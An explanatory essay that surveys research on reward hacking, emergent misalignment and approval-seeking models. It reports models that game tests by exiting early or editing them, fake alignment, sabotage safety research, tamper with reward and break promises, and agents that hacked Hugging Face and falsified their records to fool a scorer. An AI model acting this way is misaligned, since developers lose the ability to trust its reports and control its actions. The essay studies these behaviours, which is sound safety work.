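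In the most discussed experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that the models could hack. Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs* that the models that learned to hack went on to misbehave in other settings, where they sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment. When the training prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked, but the misbehaviour didn't spread.

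Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a program could pass only by cheating, for example by exiting before the tests ran. They measured misbehaviour by averaging ten scores, eight from an automated auditor that held conversations with the model and two from staged scenarios, one of which gave the model a chance to frame a colleague for a financial offence. Models that learned to hack under an ordinary prompt misbehaved more than models that had never learned to. When the prompt added that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", models that learned to hack scored about the same as models that had never hacked.

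Both groups of hackers ended up cheating nearly every time, so training had rewarded much the same behaviour in each. The selection argument can't explain why two policies that behave and score the same on the training tasks should behave differently elsewhere. Turner's account can, because the prompt changes what the model is thinking when it gets the reward. On his view, reward strengthens "cheat when they have said it's fine" in one group and "cheat when they would rather I didn't" in the other.

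This is good evidence that reward alone doesn't determine an agent's aims, but it is less reassuring for developers than it might seem. Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same protection with documents instead of a prompt. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents describing a world in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws. The model seemed to accept this. It spoke well of hacking, defended it in debates, and judged its own hacks more favourably. But after the same reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than reward-hacking models that hadn't been trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs against their 0.25 to 0.36.

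Jose and Stastny suspect that pretraining text had already linked reward hacking with bad behaviour, and that the new documents strengthened the link even though they argued against it. To test whether documents could create a new link, they wrote some claiming that AI systems that hack rewards tend to judge right and wrong by consequences alone. Learning to hack barely changed how the model answered ethical questions. When the model read these documents before learning to hack, it judged by consequences much more often. The rewards had nothing to do with ethics, so the model's ethical answers changed because of what it had read about AI systems that hack rewards.

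For approval, this suggests that an assistant rewarded for flattery might learn more than how to flatter. A model that has read about manipulative AI systems and is rewarded for praising a bad business plan could become more manipulative in general. Telling it during training that some raters score praise too highly might reduce this effect. These are guesses by analogy, because Jose and Stastny's experiment had no human raters and tested only one model on one set of tasks.

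### How well the results replicate

Other groups have had mixed success reproducing the Anthropic result. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. In one version, they described the hacks in the prompt and asked the models not to use them. The models learned to hack anyway under most settings, but broad misbehaviour appeared unevenly. In the worst runs of this version, the average rate of misbehaviour across their tests was only 4% to 6%, and the largest model hardly changed.

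When the models learned about the hacks from documents instead, the two largest rates were 12.8% and 10%. Most of the increase came from the scenario about framing a colleague, which the model did 65% of the time in one run. Two of the four models never learned to hack in that version. According to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from prompts that permitted hacking. Many of the runs showed so little misbehaviour that such a prompt may have had little to prevent.

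*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) lists further limits found by other researchers. Permission in the prompt gives only partial protection against hacking in reinforcement learning. Part of the benefit may come from training with any fixed prompt, since a model can associate its new behaviour with that prompt whatever the words mean. After training, a sentence that resembles the permission can also trigger the misbehaviour, even if it means the opposite. Anthropic has nevertheless described using the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Framing therefore seems to have a real but unreliable effect, which may depend less on the model's understanding of permission than the results first suggested.

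Golechha and colleagues found that, with a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, one model often worked towards an honest solution in its written reasoning and then hacked without mentioning it. These runs also showed less broad misbehaviour. The researchers suggested that the model had memorised the hack without the reasoning about cheating that might have spread to other situations. On Turner's theory, a hack without thoughts about cheating would leave little for the updates to generalise from.

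### Honest answers reached for the wrong reasons

The converse case is a model that thinks about cheating and then behaves honestly. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 experiment that Turner supervised, shows that training on honest answers can still teach a model to cheat. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini programming problems in which one of the listed tests was wrong. They used a system prompt that urged the model to pass every test, even by writing a special case for the wrong one, and the model did so 28% of the time.

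The researchers then kept only honest solutions and checked many of them by hand, which left 146. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions with the urging removed from the prompt and tested it on new problems of the same kind. The model cheated significantly more than before. Training on honest answers produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on answers that were all cheats.

The reasoning that accompanied the honest answers shows why. The model mentioned the tests in half of this reasoning and said it intended to pass them in about a third. On a problem about finding the smallest of three numbers, it noticed that a test expected the wrong answer and considered adding a special case to get round it, but then wrote the correct program. Fine-tuning reinforced these thoughts along with the correct program. Because nothing in the prompt encouraged such thoughts, the model learned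 to have them unprompted.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less after the same training, though still more than they did after training with the urging left in. The method therefore teaches a moderate amount of cheating, which raises the rate in models that rarely cheat and lowers it in models that often do.

Turner counted the result as a success for the view that reward reinforces the computations behind an action. Commenters were less sure that it favoured his view over others. One argued that researchers had long expected training to reward models that did the right thing for the wrong reasons. Another said the experiment shows that reinforcing written reasoning makes that reasoning more common, which few people doubted, but doesn't establish Turner's broader claim that an update strengthens whatever hidden computation actually produced the answer.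 In principle, the update might instead strengthen another computation that could produce the same words more easily. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates selected answers, and tested only this kind of programming task.

Even so, the result suggests that accurate ratings may not be enough to prevent approval-seeking. Suppose a developer warns the business-plan assistant that founders dislike criticism, collects its reviews, and keeps only those that report the delivery cost. Many of these reviews may still contain thoughts about how the founder will react. If the developer trains on them without the warning, the assistant could learn to dwell on founders' reactions and later give a founder a gentler review than the figures justify, even though the overseer approved only honest reviews.

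### A model that learned to pursue the grader

The experiments so far mostly show training spreading a habit or an attitude. *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports something closer to an agent that wants its reward. The researchers gave an Anthropic model the size of Claude Opus extensive reinforcement learning on 80 tasks they knew it could hack. The tasks came from Anthropic's production training, and the researchers meant the result as a plausible picture of what might happen if a developer made little effort to prevent hacking.

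In simulated tests after this training, the model took harmful actions to get a high score, and its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. It would even tamper with its own reward. The version from before this training never launched an unauthorised attack in the same kind of simulation. But the trained model behaved well when there was no clear grader or when misbehaving would not have earned it anything. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the task at hand.

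Both models had learned to hack programming or similar production tasks, but hacking led MacDiarmid and colleagues' model to sabotage and harmful goals that had little to do with a score, while Qi and colleagues' model became preoccupied with scoring well. The variety of the 80 tasks may have helped to make the grader the main thing they had in common, as the 2026 toy model would predict. The model's size or what it had read may also have contributed to the difference. Qi and colleagues' result doesn't settle Turner's prediction, because a willingness to tamper in some simulations does not show a reliable preference for reward over the task.

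If a model like this behaves well when no grader is present, that is less reassuring when the grader is a person, because a chat assistant that treated its user's reaction as its score would almost always have a grader.

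## Telling approval-seekers from agents shaped by approval

An approval-seeker and an approval-shaped agent can have identical training records, so a developer can only tell them apart by finding a situation in which their motives lead to different behaviour.

Researchers ran into this problem with much simpler agents. In one well-known case, a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues, and a group that included Rohin Shah, published work on such cases. They called the problem goal misgeneralization, in which an agent behaves well in training while following a goal its designers didn't intend. As *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* points out, the agent's behaviour looks correct on the levels it trained on, so somebody has to move the coin to find out which goal the agent is following. Approval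 and good work also go together for most of training, and the equivalent of moving the coin is to change who approves or what they approve of.

### Where the agents part

Suppose three assistants review the home-cooking plan, which shows a profit of 9 dollars a box but actually loses 3 dollars. The first is an approval-seeker. The second is a well-shaped agent, which learned from careful overseers to look for errors and report them. The third is a badly shaped agent, which learned from proud overseers to give compliments.

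| Situation | Approval-seeker | Well-shaped agent | Badly shaped agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will ever read or rate the review, and the assistant knows this | Has no reason either to praise or to warn, so any other motives it has decide | Reports the delivery cost | Praises the plan |
| A more credulous overseer takes over, who believes whatever the assistant writes | Writes whatever will please most, and may invent a customer survey | Gives the same warning as before | Gives the same praise as before, and invents nothing new |
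| The assistant learns that the rating form counts a profit of 9 dollars as the right answer | Reports a profit of 9 dollars | Reports the loss and says that the form is wrong | Praises the plan as usual, whatever the form says |
| The assistant can draft the guide that overseers will use to rate its later reviews | Writes a guide that makes high ratings easy, if it cares about later ratings | Tells overseers to check every cost | Writes a gushing guide, and would do the same if the guide were for rating some other system |

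The approval-seeker changes its behaviour when the facts about the rating change, while the other two change theirs only when the facts about the plan change. So a developer can't learn much from a single flattering review. The developer has to keep the plan the same, change the overseer, and see whether the review is different.

Developers want agents that fit the third column, but writing down good rules in advance doesn't guarantee that result. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that models trained on a constitution forbidding them to game evaluations still learned to cheat on programming tasks once reinforcement learning rewarded cheating.

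The entries also describe pure cases. A real assistant might like compliments and care a little about both errors and ratings, in proportions that vary with the task. The test in the first row is hard to set up, because the developer has to observe the assistant while convincing it that nobody is watching.

### Reward optimization and specification gaming

By 2025 language models were cheating on their tasks often enough that people asked Turner whether his 2022 essay had been wrong. He began drafting a partial concession, then decided that the essay was about something other than this cheating. He blamed the confusion on the phrase "reward hacking", which Amodei and colleagues had defined in 2016 in a way that covered two kinds of behaviour.

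The first is reward optimization, in which a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake. It might overwrite its reward function to always return the largest possible number, or search for an input that its reward model scores absurdly high. The second is specification gaming, which Turner's essay never ruled out and which he thinks accounts for nearly all cheating by language models.

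The distinction is fairly clear when a program does the grading, but less clear when a person does. An assistant that praises the home-cooking plan has found an unintended way to get a high rating, which is specification gaming. But an approval-seeker and an assistant with a habit of complimenting people would both write that review, so calling it specification gaming doesn't settle which of them wrote it. Turner accepted that reward optimization need not involve tampering and also includes choosing an action because it will earn the most reward. He said that there were no experimental data on the kind that doesn't involve tampering.

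Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) tried to lead Claude gradually towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials, even though the function was plainly broken. His point would hold even if the count were five or six times as high, because Claude would still have left the function alone in more than 99.8% of trials.

This is decent evidence that a model that has learned to game its tasks won't usually go on to tamper, but weaker evidence about approval-seeking. An approval-seeker can get its 8 from the proud overseer by praising the plan, and has good reason not to edit the stored score if it expects somebody to notice. Rare tampering can also matter in a long training run. At one trial in 4,000, a million trials would contain about 250 cases, and if each earned a high reward, the updates would make tampering more common. Some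 later models have tampered more readily, including the one that Qi, Wright and colleagues trained on 80 hackable tasks.

### What a model means by "reward"

Models that write out their reasoning sometimes mention reward. Suppose the business-plan assistant writes "to get a higher reward, I should praise the plan". Turner listed four things this might mean.

- The assistant may be using "reward" loosely, as another way of saying "do well".
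- It may be imitating its training text, in which AI systems talk about reward a lot.
- It may want reward as a means to some other goal, for example because a low rating would lead to an update that changes it.
- It may want reward for its own sake, which is the case his 2022 essay argued against.

Turner thought that inspecting the model's reasoning could not strictly distinguish the four readings, and that nobody knew how to test reliably why a system took an action. But the readings do predict different behaviour. An assistant that uses the word loosely should write the same review when the rating form changes, while one that wants the reward, for whatever reason, should follow the new form. The last two readings predict different behaviour only when a high rating would no longer serve the assistant's other goal, which is much harder to arrange than a change of form.

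Turner sets three conditions for proving him wrong. The system must prefer reward over the task in more than 70% of varied choices. It must have acquired this preference through standard reinforcement learning, without being told to maximise reward or fine-tuned on examples of doing so. And it must try to influence the reward signal itself by tampering with the reward function, changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

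The condition about standard training is fair, since Turner claims only that reward optimizers won't arise spontaneously. The 70% threshold fits the word "reliably" in his definition, but an assistant that sacrificed good work for ratings 40% of the time would be a serious problem without contradicting his prediction.

The condition about influencing the signal is the hardest one to apply to approval. It requires more than Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, which depends only on which option the agent prefers. Read literally, the condition might cover an assistant that flatters the proud overseer, because it deceives the person who assigns the rating. But suppose the same assistant reports the delivery cost to a careful overseer purely to get the 9, or learns that an overseer loves short paragraphs and writes nothing else, at the expense of the analysis. In both cases it deceives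 nobody and changes no stored value, so it fails the condition even though its motive is the same. The condition therefore partly measures whether the agent needed to interfere. A better test for approval would offer a choice between writing a good review that nobody rates and a bad one that gets a high rating, and repeat the choice with many kinds of overseer.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

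*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, uses a setup close to the one in the third row of the table. Its graders are automated, so the results apply to human approval only by analogy.

The obvious method is to state in the prompt what the grader likes and see whether the model follows it, but models notice that they are being tested. In one transcript, a model had to choose between its users' preference and its grader's, and it sided with the users because it reasoned that graders would reward that. An experimenter who saw only the choice would have classed the model as shaped by approval rather than seeking it.

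The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs before the test began. They fine-tuned it on thousands of invented memos, news articles, training manuals and other documents, which described what various parties preferred but never how an AI system behaved. One copy of the model was trained on documents saying that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, and another copy was trained on documents saying the reverse. Both copies then wrote programs from prompts that didn't mention anyone's preferences.

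If R is the share of programs with a given feature f, such as single quotation marks, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{leadership does not}) - R(\text{leadership wants } f,\ \text{grader does not})$$

A model that uses single quotation marks out of habit uses them equally often in both copies, so its gap is zero. If the rates were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means the model's choices favour the leadership.

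In early experiments the researchers described only one party's taste at a time, and models tended to assume that everybody else shared it. A model that wanted only to please its users could then adopt the grader's style in the belief that users liked it too. Describing two parties with conflicting tastes removes that explanation. In the business-plan example, one copy of the assistant would read that graders love encouragement and founders want to hear every hidden cost, and another copy would read the opposite. A well-shaped assistant should warn founders in both cases, a badly shaped one should praise the plan in both, and an approval-seeker should do whichever the graders like.

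To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other kinds of task, it showed the version trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attributed this mainly to that version's training, because the original model already favoured the grader.

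They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at intervals during capability-focused reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. Gaps between two other parties, such as users and a fictional European law on coding style, changed comparatively little.

The test with quotation marks involved only harmless behavior, so the researchers also tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

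| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise, believing the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the late version, the odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times higher under the first belief than under the second, while in the early version they were about twice as high. Before reading any documents, the late version already broke the promise nearly as often as it did under the first belief, so it may have already believed that finishing was what counted. A second test, about falsifying records, showed a similar pattern.

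The documents changed what the model did as well as how it talked, so the loose-talk reading is unlikely for this model on these tasks. But the result doesn't meet Turner's first condition, because breaking the promise also finished the task, so the model never had to give up the task to get the reward. The method also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. A model that wants a good score for its own sake would switch its behavior, and so would one that wants a good score to avoid being modified.

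The method also detected effects of cheating. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that it had trained on programming tasks until they learned to edit the tests. In one comparison of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for its version of Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests. Learning only to edit tests should not have changed the models' preferences in coding style, so the gpt-oss-120b version, at least, seems to have learned something broader about graders.

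The researchers list several reasons for caution. All the results about change over training come from a single run of one model. The tasks were mostly short, and models didn't always recall the documents while working. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, so finding nothing in a new model might only mean that the model hadn't absorbed the documents.

### Models that reason about their graders

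Apollo's and OpenAI's experiments followed an observation that during the same training, o3's written reasoning was increasingly about how its tasks were scored and who might be checking. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya reported this in a March 2026 post for OpenAI. They call it metagaming, after the term for a player who uses knowledge from outside a tabletop game to decide what a character does. It covers speculation about hidden tests, monitors and reward, correct or not.

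Metagaming increased in tests of ability as well as tests of good conduct. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, since in one test metagaming rose while the amount of reasoning stayed about constant. The model also began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was judging it, so a search for the word "reward" would have missed some cases. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign of the villainous persona seen in experiments on emergent misalignment, and successful cheating in training stayed very rare. The model was often similarly preoccupied with its grader on ordinary tasks such as fixing bugs, according to a reply to a reader under a copy of their post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*.

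Safety training had mixed effects. In the test about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test with an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where the model had a reason to underperform on purpose, both metagaming and misconduct rose. Even in the records test, the model may have acquired better motives or may just have stopped writing down the old ones.

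A model can also respond to a grader without writing about it. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. The paper also cites Anthropic's studies of its own models' internal activity. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of attention to a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. For Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This is better evidence than any written remark because it shows that the representation affected what the model did.

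*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes an even simpler test of o3. The prompt asks for one kind of number, odd or even, and contains a tag hinting that the other kind earns the reward. The model followed the hint more often late in training than earlier. It sometimes did so even after the prompt said that following the hint would be misaligned, or that a human would review its reasoning if it did. In some of those cases it convinced itself that the threat of review was a bluff. According to the fuller copy of the post, the model ignored the hint when the tag described a cost or a loss, but increasingly followed hints about a "score" or "grade" as training went on.

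This comes closer to Turner's first condition than the broken promise does, because the model gives up what the user asked for and gets only the apparent reward. But the evidence comes from one toy task rather than a varied set, and the model didn't try to alter the signal. After safety training, the released o3 followed the hint less often than the late version.

Not everyone thinks that models in ordinary use behave like this. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* separates "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit", which is nearly the distinction between a badly shaped agent and an approval-seeker. According to the essay, Claude Opus often makes its work look more successful than it is, and continues to do so even though a user can easily get it to agree that this particular user hates it. An agent trying to satisfy the user, or even to fool an undiscerning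 judge into thinking the user was satisfied, ought to stop at that point, whereas a habit would persist.

One critic replied that models do adapt to what they think a grader wants, and pointed to the experiments with invented documents. The essay's author said that they already accepted this, and that their claim was that the behaviour depends on context. So both accounts can be right about the same model, which may pursue the score on tasks that resemble its training and fall back on reflexes in a long conversation with a person. A developer would have to run the tests in the table separately for each kind of use.

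### Which reward the agent wants

The table treats "cares about ratings" as a single motive. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Alex Mallen argues that the reasons to expect reward-seeking agents apply equally well to several similar motives. An agent might want the highest reward for the whole episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward. It might want the strongest reinforcement for its current action only. Or it might want to be the system the developer chooses to release, even if that means getting less reward.

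The two-day job from the discussion of approval-directed agents shows how these agents differ. In that job, slipping in a note on Monday lowers the assistant's rating that day by one point and raises Tuesday's rating for praise by two. Suppose also that the developer will read both days' work before releasing the assistant and reject any version that leaves such notes or misses the delivery cost.

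| What the agent wants | Monday | Tuesday | Total rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest total over the two days | Adds the note | Praises the plan | 16 |
| The highest rating for each action by itself | Leaves the note out | Praises the plan | 15 |
| To be released | Leaves the note out | Warns about delivery | 11 |
| To find and report errors (well-shaped) | Leaves the note out | Warns about delivery | 11 |

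The last two agents behave identically. The agent that wants to be released would pass a review that the other two fail, and would also pass most of the tests in the earlier table, as long as it suspected the developer might be looking.

Developers can't always distinguish an agent that seeks reward for the whole episode from one that seeks reinforcement only for its present action. A language model usually gets one reward at the end of an episode, and every action shares it, so the best action for the episode is also the best for its own reinforcement. The two kinds of agent act differently when training gives each step its own reward, as MONA does. Mallen thinks an agent that cares only about its present action might be somewhat safer, because taking over in a single action would be nearly impossible, but doesn't assume that such agents would fail to cooperate with one another.

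What Mallen calls an honest test is one way to catch an agent that wants reward now. The developer truthfully offers the agent full control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated container, and sees whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The assistant would get a form that lets it rate its own review 10, with a true statement that the developer will see what it does. An agent that cares only about the current reward should take the 10, even though this may end its chances of release. Both an agent that wants to be released and a well-shaped one should decline.

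Honest tests have other weaknesses. The agent may not believe the offer, since developers have good reason to set traps. If developers penalise agents that accept, they may teach the next version to disbelieve such offers, or select for one that cares more about release than about reward. Mallen expects this to be a general pattern, in which developers notice a fault, train until it disappears, and may end up with an agent whose motive is harder to notice.

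The "nobody is watching" row is also less decisive than it looks. An approval-seeker may have learned to act on the chance that it is in training, however small that chance seems. Because unwatched cases don't affect its ratings, such an agent will keep reviewing the plan as if somebody were about to score it.

Other agents want approval as a means to something else, as Cotra's Alex might. Mallen gives a reason to expect fewer of these than one might think. An agent that seeks high ratings to serve a distant goal has to keep reasoning from the goal to the rating. If that reasoning never changes what the agent does in training, the reasoning may disappear and leave only the interest in ratings. But even a small interest in long-term power could matter a great deal if the agent had a chance to act on it without losing reward. Mallen also describes an assistant that doesn't fit neatly into either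 column of the table. It sincerely wants to do what its users want, but training has convinced it that they want whatever gets rewarded, so it behaves much like an approval-seeker until somebody persuades it otherwise.

Commenters on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disagreed about what these variants showed about o3. One reader thought that a model that grabbed such an obvious reward must be close to wanting reward on the episode, because an agent with longer-term plans would not give itself away for so little gain. An author of the related work replied that "we can't tell what it is", because the model often reasoned that nobody would catch it or that the developers intended the hint, so it hadn't knowingly revealed anything. The model might also be right to think that developers wouldn't bother to retrain it over a trick with an odd number. The same author doubted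 that this model had a coherent long-term plan, because they thought it wasn't capable enough.

### Agents that went after the scorer

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two people to investigate with a member of Redwood Research. One of the investigators was Ajeya Cotra, who had written the story of Alex four years earlier. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

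Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway, but believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented the check that worried them. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Some of the agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, their stated reason was to trick the scorer, never to fool a person.

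This resembles the third row of the table on a large scale, with agents acting on a mistaken belief about the scoring. An agent with a fixed habit of cheating would have had little reason to investigate a scorer it had never encountered. The agents' attempts to deceive the scorer also look like the influence on the signal that Turner asked for. But his first condition requires a choice between the task and the reward, and an agent with an impossible task has no such choice. And METR studied agents that had joined the message exchange, so its findings don't show how a typical agent would behave.

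The agents also don't fit the simplest picture of an agent that wants its own score. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail, so that the others could learn about the scorer. This was partly because many volunteers had little to lose. The agents recruiting them looked for those with little of their budget left, or told them that they had already spoiled their chances. But METR also found that agents joined the attack because they thought it would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their peers, even though they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. An agent could have learned that inclination from approval, and here it served a plan to deceive a scorer. METR didn't investigate how training produced any of this behaviour.
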